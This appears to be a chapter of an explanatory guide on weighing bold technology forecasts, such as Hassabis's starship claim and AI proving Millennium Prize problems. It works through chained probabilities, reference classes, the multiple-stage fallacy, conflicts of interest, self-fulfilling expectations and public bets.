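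| Step, if the ones above it have happened | Chance by the end of 2030 | Chance by the end of 2060 | Would more intelligence speed it up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI exists | 50% | 95% | Partly |
| AGI produces a starship design that engineers think would work | 20% | 70% | Yes, apart from testing the engine |
| Someone commits the money and starts to build | 10% | 30% | Hardly |
| All three | 1% | 20% | |

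The deadline makes a twentyfold difference. If AGI arrives in early 2030, it has less than a year to design the ship and persuade someone to pay for it. A deadline thirty years later would leave time for engine tests and several changes of government.

A reader who rejects the invented numbers can still use Hassabis's 50% chance of AGI. If nobody would build a starship without AGI, the whole claim has at most a 50% chance, even if everything after AGI is certain. "I think that will begin to happen" sounds more confident than a 50% chance.

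We can use six dated forecasts and targets for space settlement by O'Neill and Musk as a reference class. All were due by the end of 2026, and none has come true. Laplace's rule, with forecasts in place of years, gives the next one a chance of 1/(6 + 2), or 12.5%. Four of the six are Musk's dates for one rocket, so the six are weaker evidence than six independent forecasts would be. All six also concern Mars or the space near Earth. An interstellar ship is so much harder that its chance should be far lower than 12.5%.

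If construction were to start by 2030, someone should already be testing a suitable engine, and the project should appear in a budget. As far as is publicly known, neither has happened. Suppose the chance of seeing no such signs by now is 20% if the claim is going to come true and 95% if it isn't. Their absence then multiplies the odds of the claim coming true by 0.20/0.95, which lowers a 1% chance to about 0.2%.

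It is unclear what Hassabis would accept as failure. He said "if everything goes well", and since something goes badly in any five years, that condition could excuse any failure. If AGI doesn't arrive by 2030, he can also fairly say that nobody has tested the claim. When he discussed the subject again in February 2026, he gave no date for settling the galaxy, so he may no longer hold his original view.

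### Do long chains make everything look unlikely?

Anyone can make a claim look very unlikely by splitting it into enough steps. Ten steps with an 80% chance each multiply to an 11% chance overall, and twenty multiply to 1%. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy.

*Multiple stage fallacy*, a summary of his argument, gives the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75%.

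Silver may have been right to start low, since Trump surprised many people. The mistake is clearer in the last two stages. Once Trump had won the early contests, he was a much stronger candidate than Silver had pictured, so Silver should have given him higher chances in the later stages. Trump also skipped a stage, because he won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention. A third problem is that people prefer moderate probabilities. For a claim with ten steps to have a 90% chance, each step needs about a 99% chance, and few people are willing to give ten estimates that high.

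Yudkowsky advises against multiplying the conditional probabilities of a claim's steps altogether, which seems too strong. The arithmetic is correct, and a reader who refuses to do it can easily overlook a necessary step, such as paying for the starship. The opposite method, listing alternative routes to an outcome, can mislead just as badly. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that a long list of routes can inflate the probability. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one works.

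It helps to use only three or four steps, and to ask at each one what else would have changed if the earlier steps had happened. Someone who gives 80% to each of the four premises of the optimistic case gets 41% for the whole case. But a world with AGI and much more research might also adopt inventions faster than ours. Raising the last three premises to 90% for that reason gives 58%. It can also help to look for ways the outcome could happen without one of the steps, and to guess the total before multiplying. If the guess and the product are far apart, at least one of them is wrong.

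The result for Hassabis passes these checks. The chain has three steps, and doubling both invented numbers only raises the result from 1% to 4%.

### The same test on a claim that came true

A procedure that rejected every bold claim would be right most of the time, but it would be useless. So we can test this one on a bold claim that came true, that AI would soon help to prove one of the Millennium Prize problems. The reader in this example is in early 2025 and doesn't know what happened later.

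"Soon" could mean by the end of 2030. The claim could count as true if mathematicians or an independent proof checker have confirmed a proof and an AI system supplied an essential part of it. If the criterion were instead that the Clay Institute had awarded the prize, its two-year rule would leave the claim undecided until at least late 2028.

| Step, if the ones above it have happened | Sceptical reader | Middling reader | Hopeful reader |
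|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches research level in mathematics by 2029 | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Someone uses it seriously on these problems | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| It helps to prove at least one by the end of 2030 | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Checkers confirm the proof by then | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| All four | 2% | 12% | 38% |

These numbers are also invented. Anyone inventing them today knows the answer, so a reader in 2025 might have chosen lower ones.

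The reference classes gave different estimates. People had solved one Millennium problem in the 25 years since the institute announced them. At that rate, the chance that anyone would solve another by the end of 2030, with or without AI, was about 22%. A user on the Manifold Markets question *Will at least one of the remaining Millenium Problems be solved before 2030?* instead counted one solution in 500 years of combined waiting, and got 9% (the calculation gives 8.4%).

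Forecasts for AI also varied widely. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when AI could solve long-standing problems of this kind. Taken together, the researchers gave an even chance of this happening within 27 years, by about 2050. They expected even ordinary theorems fit for a top journal to take 22 years. In February 2025, 14 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 39% chance that an AI would solve one of the problems before 2030, although their question required the AI to work independently.

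The near-term signs were much better than for starships. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad, one point short of gold. In December OpenAI reported that its o3 model solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems on which earlier models scored under 2%. The work was also almost all thinking, and a computer could check the result, so nobody had to wait for a pilot plant or a launch window.

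The procedure would have given the wrong answer if used to judge the claim simply true or false. Even the hopeful reader would have put its chance of coming true by 2030 below 50%, and it came true in November 2026. The middling reader's estimate of 12% would get a poor Brier score of 0.77. But a 12% chance is a reason to keep following the claim, and it is twelve times the probability the same method gives for the starship.

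The middling reader partly made the error Yudkowsky describes. If AI reached research level by 2029, it would probably have been improving fast and might soon pass that level, so 30% for a proof was too low. There were also six problems to choose from. Even a 10% chance of solving each would give a 47% chance of solving at least one, if the chances were independent.

The reader could have corrected the earlier estimate by repeating the exercise after AI won gold at the olympiad in July 2025. Raising the first three numbers to 80%, 95% and 40% would have lifted the total to 27%. The few forecasters on Metaculus instead lowered their estimate, and by June 2026 they gave only a 26.5% chance of an independent solution before 2030.

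### Speakers with something to sell

Vlad Tenev made one of the better early forecasts, though he had a commercial interest in the subject as co-founder of Harmonic, a company that builds AI for mathematics. He gave it in September 2024 on a podcast run by Sequoia Capital, one of Harmonic's investors, in the episode *Why Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim of Harmonic Think AI Is About to Change Math*. He guessed that a person and an AI together would solve a Millennium problem in 2028. He also said Navier–Stokes "might be 2026" and the Riemann Hypothesis 2029.

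OpenAI announced its proof of one version of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and the Riemann proof came three years before the date Tenev had predicted. Even after the 2025 olympiad, he and his co-founder still expected the first solution in 2027 or 2028, according to the podcast Summation. A reader who dismissed Tenev's forecast because of his financial interest would have dismissed one that was, if anything, too cautious.

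Such interests are still a reason to be careful. Barfield (2025) observes in *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really 'coming into view'* that predictions of AGI help to justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing hardware and the energy to run it. Altman published his 2024 essay while OpenAI was raising billions. The promise of a repaired climate is especially convenient for companies whose data centres burn gas. Joshi found little evidence for many of the claims about AI's climate benefits.

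Regulation gives speakers another motive. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield that companies make everyone depend on them by describing their technology as so dangerous that only they can be trusted with it. Hassabis had a more public-spirited aim. He told Axios that he had chosen "a little bit provocative" terms, such as "foothills of the singularity", partly to make governments and economists prepare. He may well be right that they should. But because he chose these phrases partly for their effect, a reader should give them less weight than his dates and probabilities.

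A simple rule shows how much an interest matters:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the statement if it is true / chance of the statement if it is false)

Suppose a reader gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. An expert with nothing to gain would make the claim 60% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false, so hearing it from her multiplies the odds by 6 and raises the chance to 60%. A company head who needs investors might make it 90% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false, so hearing it from him instead raises the chance only to 22%.

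His statement is therefore very weak evidence for the claim, but it isn't evidence against it. The chance shouldn't fall below 20% merely because someone with shares agrees with the claim. The rule applies only to testimony, which the reader has to take on trust. If he offers an argument, the reader can check it.

Readers can judge the Riemann proof without knowing Alpöge's motives because other people can check it, which isn't yet possible for a forecast about 2030. Alpöge announced the proof the day after Anthropic's shares started trading, as the price was falling. He wrote that the timing was "horrible" and that the "obvious cynical view" of it was false, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026). Readers can't verify his motives, but Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician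 at the University of Waterloo, repeated the computer checks independently and found no errors.

Optimism inside the companies may also be sincere. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University suggested to Barfield that people who believe in the current methods are more likely to work for the companies using them. If so, the leaders mean what they say, but they are still a biased sample.

Critics have interests too. In 1954 the president of a Cleveland power company called Strauss's prediction of nearly free electricity a myth. He sold electricity for a living, but he was right. Academics may compete for grants to develop other approaches to AI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known sceptics, sells books that criticise current AI and once sold an AI company to Uber. The same rule applies to him. A prediction of failure from someone who always predicts failure should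 hardly change anyone's mind, but his arguments may still be good.

### Promises that pay for themselves

A forecast can also help to bring about what it predicts. Sociologists have studied this since at least the 1990s. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, treat expectations as part of how people develop a technology, since promises affect who joins a project and who pays for it. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that expectations matter most before a product reaches the market, when investors have to keep paying although nobody has shown that it is useful.

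Computer chips are the standard example. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a regular pace. Manufacturers came to use the trend as a timetable. Each invested because it expected its rivals and suppliers to keep up, which they did for decades.

Promises about AGI could work the same way, but only if the money goes to whatever is holding the goal back. Investors who believe Altman buy chips and power stations, which may well bring AGI closer, but they don't usually buy starship engines or a larger particle accelerator. Hassabis's remark about 2030 could therefore help fulfil its first condition but do almost nothing for the rest. A promise can even make its goal harder to reach, for example if governments delayed cutting emissions because they expected AI to do it later.

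Rising investment is weak evidence that a claim is true, because investment would rise after any promise that investors believed, true or false. Funding can also fall quickly. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to a British research council that AI had fallen far short of its promises, and most British funding for it soon ended. A sceptical forecast can fulfil itself too, if it leads funders to withdraw money that the research needs.

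### Would you bet on it?

People who bet on a claim have to agree on what would settle it, and whoever is wrong loses money. In 2022 Musk wrote that AGI would most likely exist by 2029. Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it wouldn't. The technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched the offer, and other experts raised the total to $500,000 (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022, *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000*).

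Marcus wrote five conditions with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, and AI had to meet three of them:

- Watch a film and explain accurately who the characters are and what they want.
- Read a novel and reliably answer questions about it.
- Cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen.
- Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs from a description in ordinary language.
- Turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

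Even these conditions leave room for argument, since someone has to decide what "reliably" means. By late 2026 AI systems had written Lean versions of several research-level proofs, so the last condition looks much closer to being met than it did in 2022, though the cooking condition still requires a capable robot.

Kevin Kelly of the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, offered to host the bet alongside an older one. In 2002 Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet $20,000 on whether a computer would pass for human in a long written conversation by 2029. Musk hadn't replied when Wadhwa and Marcus published their article.

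They argued that he should take the bet if he believed what he said. The logic is sound for anyone who cares about the money. A person who stakes *a* to win *b* should expect a profit if

probability of winning > a / (a + b)

A bet at equal stakes is worth taking if the chance of winning is above 50%, and "most likely" means more than that. But Musk was worth about $200 billion at the time, so $500,000 meant as much to him as 25 cents would to someone with $100,000. He may have refused only because he didn't want to give his critics publicity. Accepting wouldn't have proved much either, because the bet would have been cheap advertising.

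Bets on AGI are also hard to make worthwhile, because someone who expects "radical abundance" would collect the winnings when money mattered least, and someone who expects AI to kill everyone could never collect at all. In 2017 Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan solved this by having Caplan pay first. He gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't destroyed the world by 2030. An optimist could make the same deal with a sceptic, taking money now and repaying it with interest if the abundance doesn't arrive.

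A person can also win a single bet by luck. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that the inflation-adjusted prices of five metals would fall over the next ten years. Simon won, but he would have lost the same bet in many other decades of the twentieth century.

A long public record of accurate forecasts is harder to achieve by luck if the forecaster writes down every prediction in advance and someone else grades them. Kurzweil's score of 86% is less convincing because he graded himself. The AI Futures Project also graded itself, but it published measurements that outsiders could dispute. An AI company could publish a similar review of its leaders' forecasts every year at almost no cost.
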